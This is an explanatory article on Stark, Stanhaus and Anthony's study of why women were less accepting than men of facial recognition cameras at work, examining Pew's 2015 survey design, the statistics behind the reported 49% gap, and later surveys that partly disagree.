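# Stark, Stanhaus and Anthony's Study of Gender and Workplace Facial Recognition

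## The survey question behind the study

Luke Stark, Amanda Stanhaus and Denise Anthony published *I Don't Want Someone to Watch Me While I'm Working* in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* in 2020. They asked whether male and female employees in the United States differ in how acceptable they find facial recognition cameras at work, and found women much less likely than men to approve. Royer (2021), in a summary of the same title for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the gap as 49%. Stark, the first author, researches the history and social effects of artificial intelligence at Western University in Canada. Anthony is a professor of sociology, information and health policy at the University of Michigan, and Albanese, Jacobs and Thompson (2021) describe Stanhaus in a profile as Anthony's doctoral student there.

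Stark, Stanhaus and Anthony reanalyzed a survey that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, carried out in 2015. Their result comes from the answers to one question, which Pew wrote for another purpose and on which Pew had reported no difference between men and women.

### Recognizing a face and reading an expression

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that identifies or verifies a person by comparing an image of their face with stored images. Most systems work in three steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The software first detects a face in an image. It then extracts the face's features and converts them into a mathematical representation called a template. Finally, it compares the template with one or more stored templates and produces a similarity score, which measures how closely two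 faces match.

Verification compares the new face with one stored face to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Some employers' time clocks work this way. *Stop Blaming Facial Recognition for Workplace Surveillance* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally defends the technology, likens each scan to showing an ID card at the gate. Identification searches a whole database for a match, as a camera would have to do to pick a thief out of an entire staff.

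To identify people in ordinary security footage, someone has to watch it and recognize them. FRT automates that job, and according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), an operator can easily apply it to stored video. An employer with old footage and photographs of its staff could thus work out, months later, where a given worker had been. This matters for the Pew question because the company in it keeps its footage.

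Facial expression analysis is software meant to infer emotion or attention from a face, without needing to identify the person. According to the National Academies, facial recognition compares two images, while facial analysis examines only one and uses entirely different technology. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, a later survey report, notes that some studies suggest emotion is hard, if not impossible, to infer from expressions.

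People often confuse facial recognition technology (FRT) with software that analyzes expressions. The Congressional Research Service finds no universally accepted definition of FRT, and cites a 2021 Government Accountability Office report that used the term for recognition, detection and analysis. The federal agency that tests these systems split its testing program in 2023 to separate recognition from analysis. Royer's summary of the gender study still lists software that ranks job candidates' emotional expression as a use of FRT. Employers can use either tool for workplace surveillance, meaning the collection of information about workers' conduct, location, communications or performance. But Pew asked in 2015 about cameras that identify people and did not mention emotion, so the answers are not evidence of what people think about expression analysis.

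### How Pew ran the survey

Rainie and Duggan (2016) reported the results in *Privacy and Information Sharing* on January 14, 2016. The survey asked about bargains in which people give up personal information in return for something. Each of the 461 respondents, all US adults, read six vignettes, or short descriptions of situations to judge. One described the office cameras, and the others covered online medical records, a grocery loyalty card, a tracking device from a car insurer, a social media site for a school reunion, and a smart thermostat. Respondents chose "acceptable", "not acceptable" or "it depends" for each, then explained the choice in their own words. The research also included nine online focus groups, held in January 2015 with 80 people in all.

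The respondents came from KnowledgePanel, a standing panel that the research firm GfK recruits by random sampling and supplies with internet access where a household has none. The methodology chapter of Pew Research Center's *Privacy and Information Sharing* lets a reader follow the numbers down. GfK invited 1,537 English-speaking panelists to join a smaller panel in January 2014. Of these, 607 joined and completed a first survey, and 461 of the 607 took part in the survey with the six vignettes, about 30% of those originally invited. The methodology dates the fieldwork to January 27 through February 16, 2015. (The list of scenarios on Pew Research Center's site has it starting a day later.)

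GfK weighted the answers, counting some respondents more and others less, so that the sample would match the adult population on gender, age, education, race, Hispanic origin, household income, metropolitan area, region and internet access. This made the sample resemble American adults, as Pew needed, but because GfK did not weight by employment, it does not directly ensure that the employed respondents resemble American workers. That is a real weakness in a study of employees, though an unavoidable one when using data collected for another purpose.

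The margin of error for the full sample is 5.8 percentage points either way, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

### One answer to several questions

At the start of the office vignette, several of the respondent's co-workers have recently had personal belongings stolen at work. The respondent could easily be next, which gives them much more reason to want cameras than the theft of company stock would.

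The company in the scenario plans to install high-resolution security cameras that use FRT to help identify the thieves and make the workplace more secure. Pew did not offer respondents a milder alternative, such as lockers or the same cameras without the recognition software.

In the vignette, the company can also keep the recordings for as long as it likes, so it would not have to delete them when the thefts stop or a worker leaves.

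Finally, the company could use the footage to track "various measures of employee attendance and performance", which is unrelated to stolen belongings. Pew did not specify the measures, where the cameras would hang, who would watch the footage or what would happen to a worker with poor results.

A respondent thus had at least four things to judge: cameras as a response to theft, face recognition as a feature of the cameras, storage without limit, and use of the recordings to monitor work. Someone could accept or reject each separately, which makes sixteen possible combinations, but Pew offered only three answers. Pew Research Center's own advice on writing surveys is to ask one question at a time and avoid "double-barreled" questions, which ask people to evaluate more than one concept at once. The vignette does suit Pew's purpose of learning how people react to a whole bargain, and employers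 do tend to install systems whole. But it is poorly suited to finding out what people think of FRT in particular, because no respondent saw a version without it.

Researchers can get round this by writing many versions of a vignette, varying one element at a time (such as whether FRT is used, or whether footage is kept for a month or forever), and comparing the answers. According to the University of Michigan, Anthony has since used a vignette survey that varied several factors to study whom people would let repair their smart-home devices. The 2015 data don't allow such comparisons.

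The office vignette differs from the other five because the company has already made its plan, and the respondent cannot decline without leaving the job. A shopper, by contrast, can turn down a loyalty card, and a driver can refuse the insurer's tracking device. Respondents who chose "acceptable" for the office could therefore have meant that they would welcome the plan or only that they would put up with it.

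### What respondents said

Some 54% of adults called the office arrangement acceptable, 24% called it not acceptable, and 21% said it depended on the circumstances. Given the margin of error, the true share accepting it could plausibly be between about 48% and 60%, so acceptance was clearly more common than rejection but may not have been the majority view. More adults accepted the cameras than accepted the loyalty card (47%), the reunion site (33%) or the thermostat (27%), which are among the other bargains that Rainie and Duggan describe.

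Commentators read the 54% differently. Quartz, a business news site, took it as approval of facial recognition, under the headline *A majority of Americans would be OK with facial recognition security cameras*. In *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016), ITIF took it as approval of cameras against workplace theft, and left out face recognition, storage and performance tracking. ITIF compared the figure with a 2005 study in which only 15% agreed with such cameras, and argued that people grow used to a technology over time. It conceded that the two surveys used different methods, and that some of Pew's vignettes described one-sided tradeoffs that could have tainted the findings. The question is flawed because both readings of the 54% are possible.

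In June 2019, Pew Research Center (2019) asked about companies using FRT to track their employees' attendance automatically, without mentioning thefts. Only 30% called it acceptable, and 41% called it unacceptable. The thefts in the 2015 scenario may have raised acceptance, but they can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between 54% and 30%, because the sample and wording were different and four years had passed. Still, it would be rash to take the 2015 figure as approval of attendance tracking.

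The workplace chapter of Pew Research Center's *Privacy and Information Sharing* quotes at length from people's own explanations, which are the best evidence of what they were weighing. Many who accepted the cameras reasoned that the company owns the premises and so has the right to film there. Not all of them liked the idea. One wrote, "My employer could choose to do this, but I might be unhappy about it." Pew lists that remark among the reasons for finding the cameras acceptable, which shows that people could answer "acceptable" out of resignation. Others saw a benefit, including a focus group participant who thought the cameras would keep the workplace safe and perhaps get people to perform at their best.

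Respondents repeatedly raised the placement of cameras, accepting them at entrances, in lobbies or over cash registers but objecting to them in ordinary office areas. Rainie and Duggan quote a focus group participant who thought that filming personal work spaces would be invasive because even a diligent employee with nothing to hide might sneeze, adjust their clothing or bend over at the wrong moment on camera. This worry concerns being looked at rather than being identified or assessed, and it resembles what scholars of gender have written about women's experience at work, though the report does not give the speaker's sex.

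The strongest objections were to the shift from catching thieves to measuring work. One respondent wrote "Security cameras = yes", but rejected tracking attendance and performance outright and called the company's talk of security a lie. Another would have agreed to the original purpose if the monitoring stopped once the company had dealt with the thefts. None of the survey's answers clearly fit views like these. People who held them could answer "acceptable" with the thefts in mind, "not acceptable" with the performance tracking in mind, or "it depends", and mean much the same thing by all three.

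Unlimited storage made the slide seem more likely. Several respondents wanted to know who would have access to the footage and how the company would destroy it, and one feared that managers could save up recordings and use them all at once to make a person look bad and fire them. Many of those who refused distrusted the employer's motives. Some doubted that the cameras would stop theft and expected only more micromanagement of good employees. Face recognition itself gets surprisingly little attention in the published comments, though one respondent who accepted the company's right to know how staff spend paid time called it a reason to look for another job.

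Pew did not publish counts of these themes, so the report does not show how common each one was or whether women raised some more often than men.

The same 461 people also answered general questions about privacy. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 88% thought it important not to have someone watch or listen to them without their permission, with similar views among men and women. Since 54% accepted the office cameras, at least 42% must have held both opinions. These opinions need not conflict, because a worker may feel that an announced camera is not a secret one, that the thefts justify it, or that the employer has the right to give permission. But a person's general attitude to privacy does not reliably predict what they will say about a particular camera.

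### Pew's finding on men and women

Rainie and Duggan found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups on the office vignette, and wrote that men and women, young and old, richer and poorer were "all equally likely" to accept it. They also found no meaningful difference between women and men on the other five vignettes.

The sample is too small to support "equally likely." A copy of The Verge's news story at thevergetoday.pages.dev gives the sample as 235 men and 226 women. If weighting reduces precision as much for each group as for the whole sample, the margin of error is roughly 8 points for each sex and nearly 12 points for the difference between them. If 59% of American men and 49% of American women accepted the cameras, that ten-point gap would not be statistically significant in most surveys like this one. Pew's result is evidence against a very large difference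 among adults in general, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Pew also compared all men with all women, whether or not they had a job, although Stark and colleagues' question was about employees. According to the same news story, half of the sample was 50 or older, so it very likely included many retired people, who had to imagine the co-workers and the boss.

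## What the study found about gender and privacy

Stark, Stanhaus and Anthony asked whether female and male employees differ in accepting the cameras, and whether attitudes to privacy explain or change that difference.

Stark, Stanhaus and Anthony found that women were less accepting of workplace facial recognition than men, but found no statistically significant difference between women and men in perceptions of privacy, a result Royer calls surprising. The two findings are harder to explain together than separately, because the most obvious reason for women to reject the cameras would be that they care more about privacy.

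Royer describes the study's statistics as a multivariate analysis, evidently a regression, which estimates how gender relates to an answer while holding other characteristics constant. Neither the abstract nor Royer's summary lists those other characteristics. The authors also did a qualitative analysis of what respondents wrote in their own words, and the article's title, which is in quotation marks, is probably one of those remarks.

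### How large is the gap?

Royer quotes the main result, that women were 49% less likely "than employed men" to call the cameras acceptable. "Women" here presumably means employed women. The 49% is a relative difference, not a gap of 49 percentage points.

The 49% figure could compare probabilities. If a hypothetical 60% of employed men accept the cameras and women are 49% less likely to accept them, the women's rate is 0.51 times the men's, or about 31%.

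But it could also be a comparison of odds. The odds of an answer are the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it. If 60% of men accept, their odds of accepting are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so with an odds ratio of 0.51, the women's odds are 1.5 × 0.51, or 0.765. That is a probability of 0.765 / 1.765, or about 43%.

The same phrase can therefore describe a gap of 29 percentage points or one of 17. How far apart the two readings are depends on how common acceptance is among men:

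| Men who accept (invented) | Women who accept, if 0.51 is an odds ratio | Women who accept, if 0.51 is a ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 3% |
| 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 60% | 43% | 31% |
| 70% | 54% | 36% |

For a rare answer the choice hardly matters, but acceptance of the cameras was common.

Researchers usually analyze yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which produces odds ratios, and many people describe an odds ratio of 0.51 as "49% less likely," though this is strictly wrong. The smaller gap is therefore the better guess, but neither the abstract nor Royer's summary makes clear which ratio the authors meant.

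### Why Pew reported no difference

Pew had found no significant difference between men and women in the same survey. Both results can be correct, and several explanations could reconcile them, but none is established.

The simplest explanation for why Stark and colleagues found a significant gender gap and Pew did not is that Stark and colleagues left out people without jobs. Suppose that 260 of the 461 respondents were employed, half of them women, and that they accepted the cameras at the same 54% rate as everyone else. An odds ratio of 0.51 would then mean that about 62% of employed men and 46% of employed women accepted them. If men and women without jobs accepted them at equal rates, the gap in the whole sample would shrink to about 9 points. Pew needed a gap of nearly 12 points for significance, so it could easily have missed this one.

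The same arithmetic counts against reading the 49% as a difference in probabilities. About 72% of employed men and 36% of employed women would have had to accept, which would give a gap of around 20 points in the whole sample. Pew would very probably have noticed that, unless women without jobs were much more accepting than men without jobs. (The calculation is rough, since the 49% presumably comes from a regression and the raw gap may differ.)

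Having a job may not change people's views of surveillance very much, though. Madden and Rainie (2015) reported other answers from the same survey in *Americans’ Attitudes About Privacy, Security and Surveillance*. They found no significant difference between employed people and everyone else in how important they considered not being monitored at work.

Control variables, which a regression holds constant, could also reveal a gap that a plain comparison hides. Suppose 70% of men and 55% of women in a lower-paid group accept the cameras, compared with 50% of men and 35% of women in a higher-paid group. Women's acceptance is then 15 points below men's at each level of pay. If 70% of the women but only 30% of the men are in the lower-paid group, 56% of all men and 49% of all women accept the cameras. A plain comparison shows a gap of 7 points, while a regression that controls for pay shows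 one of 15.

A control variable can have this effect only if it is related to both gender and the answer. Pew found no significant differences on the office vignette between young and old or between richer and poorer people, so controls such as age and income would probably have less effect. Controls for other attitudes might matter more.

An analyst also has to decide how to treat "it depends," which about one respondent in five answered. Pew Research Center's *Privacy Panel Survey #4 Topline* (2016), the published questionnaire with its results, includes a combined figure of 45% for "no" and "it depends." An analyst could follow this grouping and compare "yes" with all other answers, or drop the "it depends" answers, which would raise acceptance from 54% to about 69% of the remaining adults.

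The treatment of "it depends" answers can change the result a lot. Suppose that 60% of men and 48% of women say "yes," and that 20% of each group say "it depends." The odds ratio is about 0.62 if "it depends" counts as not accepting, but 0.50 if the analyst drops those answers. Now suppose that the "yes" shares stay the same but 25% of each group say "no," so that more women than men are undecided. Dropping the undecided then raises the odds ratio from 0.62 to 0.80. Neither the abstract nor Royer's summary gives the coding that Stark and colleagues used.

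Chance could also have produced much of the gap. If about half of 130 employed men and half of 130 employed women accepted, the standard error of each group's share, or how much it would typically vary between random samples, would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 130), or 4.4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be √2 times as large, or 6.2 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 12 points either way.

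The 12-point margin does not account for weighting, which raised the margin for Pew's full sample from about 4.6 points to 5.8. A similar loss of precision here would raise the 12 points to about 15, and a 17-point gap in the survey would then be compatible with a true gap anywhere from 2 points to 32.

Small samples also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. With a margin of 12 points, researchers will call a gap significant only if it exceeds 12 points. If the true gap were 8 points, they would get a significant result about a quarter of the time, and each time they would overestimate the gap by at least half. Stark and colleagues also had to decide whom to include, what to hold constant and how to treat "it depends," and each decision was another opportunity for a gap to appear by chance. There is no sign that they searched for the combination with the most striking result, but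 it would be good to know whether the gap also appears with the others.

The small sample also weakens Pew's finding of no difference. Doberstein, Charbonneau and colleagues made this point about Pew's similar finding on age in *Measuring the Acceptability of Facial Recognition-Enabled Work Surveillance Cameras* (2021).

The direction of the gap is therefore more certain than its size. *Surveillance and the future of work*, Vitak and Zimmer's later study of employees' attitudes, cites Stark and colleagues as finding women "less approving" than men and sensibly leaves out the 49%.

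### Why a taste for privacy does not readily explain it

Vitak and Zimmer cite earlier research in which women often expressed greater concern about privacy than men did. If that difference explained the gap, attitudes to privacy would be a mediator, which is a third variable that carries some or all of the effect of one variable on another. Suppose that, regardless of gender, 40% of people who care a lot about privacy accept the cameras, and 80% of people who care less accept them. If three-quarters of women but only half of men care a lot, then 50% of women and 60% of men will accept the cameras. There would be no gap between women and men who care equally about privacy.

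This explanation works only if women and men differ in how much they care about privacy. Royer reports that they did not differ significantly. He also reports that the study measured perceptions of privacy by whether people said they did not want to be monitored at work. According to Madden and Rainie, 56% of all adults in the survey thought it important not to be monitored at work, 27% thought it unimportant, and 15% did not know or felt the question did not apply to them.

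A survey this small could have missed a modest gender difference in privacy attitudes, but such a difference wouldn't explain much. If women were 12 points more likely than men to care a lot about privacy, and caring a lot lowered acceptance by 40 points, as assumed earlier for illustration, the resulting gap in acceptance would be about 5 points (0.12 × 40). The gap in the odds example is 17 points. To account for all of it, privacy attitudes would need to differ far more between women and men or affect their answers far more.

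The survey's broader questions gave similar results. Madden and Rainie found that men and women placed similar importance on controlling who can get information about them, on controlling what others collect, and on having time completely alone. The one difference was that 84% of women, but only 74% of men, thought it important that people at work or in social situations not ask them highly personal questions. This concerns prying by acquaintances more than data collection, and it hints that women may be more wary of the people around them than of surveillance in general. But the survey asked nine such questions, and if they were independent, at least one would show a significant difference by chance more than a third of the time.

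The study's measure of privacy was about work, which makes the gender difference harder to explain. Women and men objected about equally to being monitored at work, yet they gave different answers about the cameras in the vignette. Something in the vignette, or in what women expected of it, probably matters more than monitoring itself.

One possible explanation for the gender difference is the experience of being watched. Royer notes that feminist and gender scholars describe women's heightened awareness of unwanted male attention at work. Vitak and Zimmer cite a 2018 study by Hirst and Schwabenland in which women were particularly anxious about being constantly visible after their office moved to an open-plan layout. They also cite a 2012 study of call centers by Ball and colleagues, who found that women were significantly more concerned than men about CCTV cameras. However, the women in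 the call centers were also more concerned about email monitoring, which doesn't involve being looked at, so being watched can't fully explain their concerns. In Pew's survey, women and men gave similar answers about the importance of not being watched or listened to without permission. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the question was about daily life in general, not specifically about cameras at work or attention from men.

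Stark and colleagues also considered moderation, in which a third variable changes the strength or direction of the relationship between two others. Suppose half of women and half of men care a lot about privacy. Among people who care less, 70% of both sexes accept the cameras, but among people who care a lot, 50% of men and only 30% of women do. Overall, 60% of men and 50% of women accept, as in the mediation example, but here women and men care equally about privacy, and the gap exists only among people who care a lot.

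The lack of a gender difference in privacy attitudes therefore counts against mediation but does not rule out moderation. The abstract raises the question of moderation, but neither it nor Royer reports an answer. The survey was poorly suited to answering it. Splitting 130 women and 130 men evenly by their attitude to privacy leaves 65 people in each of four groups. The margin of error on the difference between the two gender gaps is then about 24 points, double the margin on the overall gender gap, so even the 20-point contrast in the example would be too small to detect reliably.

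### What both women and men objected to

According to Royer, women and men expressed similar concerns in their written answers. They found the surveillance intrusive and thought it eroded individual autonomy. They worried about its fairness and its totalitarian quality, and argued that facial recognition could quickly lead to abuses of power.

The comments that Pew Research Center published illustrate these concerns, although Pew did not identify the writers' gender. One respondent wrote that the workplace "should not feel like a prison." Another feared being filmed every minute of the day. Even some people who accepted the cameras raised fairness, saying the surveillance had to apply to everyone. One respondent objected that "some employers are very abusive of their power to check on you."

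If women and men gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions about the cameras, women may have given the same drawbacks more weight, or they may have had other reasons that a story about stolen belongings did not prompt them to write down. The comments don't show which explanation is right, and the sample is again small. If 45% of 260 employed respondents did not simply accept the cameras, about 117 people had an objection or a condition to explain. A concern that a tenth of them raised would appear in only about a dozen comments, too few for a useful comparison of women with men.

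### The limits that the authors acknowledge

Pew's data recorded gender as male or female. Stark and colleagues call evaluations based on a binary definition "invariably partial and exclusionary," and explain that Pew's categories constrained them. Royer adds that digital systems often misgender queer and trans people. People with a particular reason to distrust software that classifies faces therefore cannot be identified in the results, and the study does not show whether they would accept the cameras more or less often than other employees.

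A more serious limit on the main result is that Pew did not ask about respondents' occupations. The authors point out that low-wage women and minority workers are overrepresented in heavily monitored work such as retail, hospital administration and childcare, so a difference between women's and men's answers may partly reflect their jobs. A cashier who already works under a camera might resent another one or hardly notice it, while a manager might expect to be the person watching the footage. Control variables cannot fully solve this, because a regression can hold constant only what the survey measured.

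The vignette was also about theft and did not mention harassment or assault. A woman might feel safer if footage could serve as evidence against a colleague who harasses her, or less safe if the harasser could watch it. Respondents had no particular reason to think of either possibility when reading about stolen belongings. Their answers show how women and men judged cameras meant to catch thieves. The gap might have been wider, narrower or even reversed if the company had promised to use the cameras against harassment.

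GfK carried out the fieldwork in early 2015, more than two years before #MeToo spread in October 2017 and many more women spoke publicly about sexual harassment and assault at work. The movement may have made women warier of giving managers a new way to watch them, but it may also have made recorded evidence more attractive to them.

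## Later surveys that agree and disagree

Stark and colleagues found their gender gap among some of the 461 people who answered Pew Research Center's questions in early 2015. Later surveys are larger or better designed, but their results are mixed. Doberstein and colleagues put Pew's scenario to thousands of Canadians but did not report the answers by gender. Vitak and Zimmer found that American women were more troubled than men by some kinds of monitoring, though not by monitoring in general. Men opposed facial recognition at work more than women did in Pew's December 2022 survey, which had a sample more than twenty times as large as in 2015.

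### The same cameras in Canada

In March 2020, Doberstein and colleagues used Pew's wording to ask 3,355 Canadians about a company that installs facial recognition cameras in response to thefts. Of the respondents, 41% found the cameras acceptable, 41% did not, and 18% said it depended. In the US survey, 54% had found them acceptable and 24% had not.

These figures represent the Canadian public only roughly, because the researchers pooled three samples. The polling company Leger surveyed 2,001 people online, about half of them from an oversample of adults aged 18 to 30. Mainstreet Research reached another 1,008 people by phone. The remaining 346 were public servants from a volunteer panel that the researchers run. Young adults were more accepting than older people, and public servants less accepting than others, so the two groups skew the results in opposite directions. The researchers also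 appear to count everyone outside the public sector as a private sector worker, although a representative sample of adults would normally include retired and unemployed people. If so, some respondents had to imagine having an employer, which is also a weakness of Pew's figures.

The Canadian sample, with 1,648 women and 1,616 men, was large enough to test the gender gap well. Before weighting, the margin of error on the difference between groups of that size is about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the men and women in Pew's 2015 survey. But the regression that Doberstein and colleagues published includes only age, sector and two measures of trust, so it neither confirms nor refutes the gap. A simple table of the same answers by gender would test the gap better than the original data allowed.

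Doberstein and colleagues' result on age is a reason not to rely on Pew's finding of no differences by age or gender. They report that Canadians over 30 were 26% less likely to accept the cameras than younger ones, with sector and trust held constant. Their table gives the 26% as a change in odds, and the same loose use of "less likely" probably lies behind Stark and colleagues' 49%. The table also gives each change per standard deviation, which for a characteristic like being over 30 is only about half of the difference between the two groups. Without this scaling, the odds of acceptance are about 47% lower for people over 30, close to the size of the reported gender gap. Pew, with its much smaller sample, could easily have missed an age gap like that.

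Only Canadians who answered "it depends" could explain their answer, and 465 did. Two coders sorted the comments using a typology of electronic monitoring from a 2020 review by Ravid and colleagues, and could assign a comment to more than one theme. The most common theme was transparency, in 36% of comments. These people wanted to know where the cameras would be and what the company would do with the footage, and most of them (143 of 171) would accept the cameras on some conditions. About 34% of comments concerned safety and administration, typically from people who accepted cameras only for catching thieves. Surveillance and authoritarianism came up in 20% of comments, including from people who suspected that the company was using the thefts as an excuse.

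Doberstein and colleagues conclude that the hint of performance tracking was the main reason for these people's reluctance. That is plausible, but their coders put only 26 comments under performance appraisal. Some comments under other headings probably reflect the same objection, since a person who wants cameras only for security is also rejecting their use to measure work.

Only 13 of the 465 comments were specifically about facial recognition, including "Security cameras are fine but without facial recognition." Face recognition also got little attention in the comments that Pew published from its 2015 survey. However, the Canadian comments include none from people who refused the cameras outright, who may have had more to say against the technology itself. Doberstein and colleagues break the themes down by age and sector but not by gender.

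### Women and men object to different things

Vitak and Zimmer surveyed 645 US adults in fall 2020. All of them had worked for the same employer throughout 2020 and had moved to remote work for at least part of the pandemic, so this sample, like the one Stark and colleagues analyzed, contains only employees. But most were office workers, and 77% had at least a bachelor's degree. The survey therefore provides little evidence about retail or warehouse workers, who are among the most heavily monitored employees.

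Vitak and Zimmer combined 14 kinds of data, 13 purposes, 6 recipients and 4 limits on the collection, which gave 4,368 possible scenarios. In one, the company collects the content of work emails only during business hours to assist in promotion decisions, and shares it with senior executives. Survey software drew 35 scenarios at random for each respondent, who rated how appropriate each one was and how much it would concern them, on scales from 1 to 7. Because the parts varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

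Averaged over all the scenarios, women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly. Average concern was practically identical after adjusting for age, time with the employer and general worries about data. But the gap between women and men varied significantly with the kind of data for both ratings (p ≈ 0.003 for each). Women found several kinds of data collection less appropriate or more concerning than men did, and Vitak and Zimmer single out health data in their discussion. Men were more concerned, and less approving, when the data would go to a direct supervisor or human resources.

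Vitak and Zimmer leave the size of each gap to a supplement, so their main text shows that women and men differ about certain practices but not by how much. Some of the eight significant differences they report may also be due to chance, because their two analyses involve about 66 such comparisons, and roughly three of those would be significant by chance alone. The overall variation between kinds of data is better supported than any one of the eight differences. The differences by purpose are much less well supported, because purposes taken together showed no significant variation between women and men.

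Facial recognition was not among the 14 kinds of data. The closest were video or images of the home workspace and attentiveness during video conferences, which an employer might measure with facial expression analysis. The survey is therefore not a replication of Stark and colleagues' result, but it makes that result less puzzling, because women and men again held similar views of monitoring in general while disagreeing about particular forms of it.

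Vitak and Zimmer suggest women have more reason to fear what an employer might do with health data, since discrimination against pregnant workers remains common. They also think women who were looking after children during lockdowns may have worried more about how monitoring would make them look. Both ideas are reasonable, but the survey did not test them, and they would not obviously apply to security cameras in an office.

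Australians gave a similar mix of answers in March 2026, when the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, surveyed 1,504 adults for its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026). Some questions concerned biometric information, meaning measurements of the body such as a face scan. According to the survey's chapter *Digital technologies*, 73% of women and 66% of men were uncomfortable with shops using this information to recognize customers and recommend products. Women were also more likely to be uncomfortable with shops using it to exclude people for past behavior (38% to 31%). However, men were more likely to call businesses untrustworthy with biometric information (56% to 49%), so women's greater discomfort with the shops can't simply come from greater distrust of business.

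Shoppers are not employees, however, and can usually go elsewhere. On work, the chapter gives only a figure for all respondents combined, 39% of whom were comfortable with biometric identity checks in work or study settings, down from 45% in 2023.

### A larger survey in which men object more

Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults from December 12 to 18, 2022. It told respondents that facial recognition can identify someone by scanning their face, and asked whether they would favor or oppose employers using it for three purposes. More people favored than opposed automatic attendance tracking (45% to 35%), but most opposed tracking how often workers take breaks (52%) and analyzing their facial expressions (70%). Pew's question treats the last of these as a use of facial recognition, although it is really facial expression analysis.

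Men opposed all three uses more than women did. The age breakdown in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of face recognition in the workplace* attributes the gap to men under 50, and the shares opposed to each use make this clear:

| Use | All men | All women | Men under 50 | Women under 50 | Men 50 and over | Women 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking attendance | 37% | 31% | 44% | 34% | 31% | 29% |
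| Tracking breaks | 56% | 49% | 64% | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| Analyzing expressions | 74% | 68% | 76% | 67% | 71% | 68% |

Among people 50 and over, the differences between men and women are not significant. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the overall gaps of 6 or 7 points, since the margin of error for a difference between all men and all women is about 3 points in a survey of this size.

Lower opposition does not necessarily mean higher approval, because about a fifth of respondents said they were not sure about each use. Pew does not publish the "favor" and "not sure" answers by gender for these questions, but it does for two others, about employers using AI analysis of people's work to decide on promotions and firings. On promotions, 49% of men were opposed, 25% in favor and 25% unsure. Among women, 46% were opposed, 19% in favor and 34% unsure. On firings, women were also less likely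 than men both to oppose the practice and to favor it.

If women were also 9 points more likely than men to be unsure about attendance tracking, then about 3 points fewer women than men would favor it, even though 6 points fewer oppose it. Women would then be both less approving than men, as Stark and colleagues found, and less opposed, as Pew found.

Uncertainty probably can't fully reconcile the two results, because the gap Stark and colleagues found is so large. For an odds ratio of 0.51, about 53% of men and 37% of women would have to favor attendance tracking. Given how many of each oppose it, about 10% of men and 32% of women would have to be unsure. That 22-point difference is far larger than the 9-point difference on promotions and firings.

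Familiarity might explain a little of the difference in uncertainty between women and men. Pew Research Center found that 44% of women and 32% of men had heard nothing at all about facial recognition at work, and people who had heard nothing were much more likely to be unsure about attendance tracking. But if women and men with the same familiarity were equally likely to be unsure, the difference in familiarity would make women only 2 or 3 percentage points more likely than men to be unsure overall.

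Men were also more likely to predict several of the consequences Pew asked about, both good and bad. 85% of men and 77% of women thought workers would feel inappropriately watched if employers used AI to analyze how people do their jobs. But men were also more likely to expect better workplace security (53% to 46%) and higher profits (44% to 32%). So the difference in the first result does not necessarily mean that men mind being watched more than women do.

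Another question in the same survey offered only "yes" and "no" as answers, and 70% of women and 61% of men said they would not want to apply to an employer that relies partly on AI to choose whom to hire. Women may have answered more negatively than men because Pew offered no "not sure" option, but the subject was also different. Another possible reason is that the hiring question asked what respondents would do themselves, while the questions on facial recognition were about employers in general. Pew's 2015 scenario was also personal, since it described the respondent's own workplace and asked if the cameras would be acceptable "to you."

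### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys differ in several ways at once:

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Possible answers | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's 2015 survey, as Stark and colleagues analyzed it | Employed people among 461 US adults | Cameras after thefts, with footage also usable to track performance | Acceptable, not acceptable, it depends | Less accepting |
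| Doberstein and colleagues, March 2020 | 3,355 Canadians | The same cameras | The same three | Not reported |
| Vitak and Zimmer, fall 2020 | 645 US employees who had worked remotely | Many combinations of data, purpose, recipient and limits | Ratings from 1 to 7 | No overall difference, but more concerned about some data |
| Pew Research Center, December 2022 | 11,004 US adults | Facial recognition for attendance, breaks and expressions | Favor, oppose, not sure | Less opposed |

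Purpose is probably the most important difference apart from the answer options. The 2015 scenario gave respondents a reason to want the cameras, while the 2022 questions described only ways of checking on workers. A survey of 2,006 Australian adults by Monash University/ANU researchers in April and May 2024 shows how much purpose can matter. According to Information Age's *Australians don't want to be monitored at work, in shops*, a news report on the survey, 80.2% would let emergency workers use facial recognition to identify the bodies of disaster or war victims, but only 16.4% would let employers use it to monitor productivity.

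The purpose of monitoring could also affect women and men differently. Perhaps men object more to bosses checking how they spend their time, and women more to cameras pointed at them. Men's strong opposition to tracking breaks would fit this idea, as would their greater concern in Vitak and Zimmer's survey about data going to supervisors. But the 2015 scenario also allowed the company to track attendance and performance, so men who dislike such tracking had good reason to reject those cameras too. The idea works only if many of them paid more attention to the thefts than to the tracking.

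The difference in population is a less promising explanation. Stark and colleagues studied employed people, while Pew's 2022 figures for men and women include people without jobs. Workers were more opposed than others (57% to 45% on tracking breaks, for example), and men are more likely than women to have a job. But if 65% of men and 55% of women were working, this would account for only about 1 point of the 7-point gender gap on breaks. The gap was also widest among people under 50, most of whom are of working age. Leaving out people without jobs would therefore be more likely to widen the gap than to reverse it.

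Almost eight years separate the two Pew surveys, and opinion may have changed in that time. In 2019, 30% of Americans called attendance tracking with facial recognition acceptable, and in 2022, 45% favored it. The wording differed, but people would ordinarily call something acceptable more readily than they would favor it, so the wording does not obviously explain the rise. If women became more accepting between the two Pew surveys and men did not, both surveys could be right about their own time. This remains a guess because, as far as these studies show, no survey has asked Americans the 2015 question again and reported the answers by gender.

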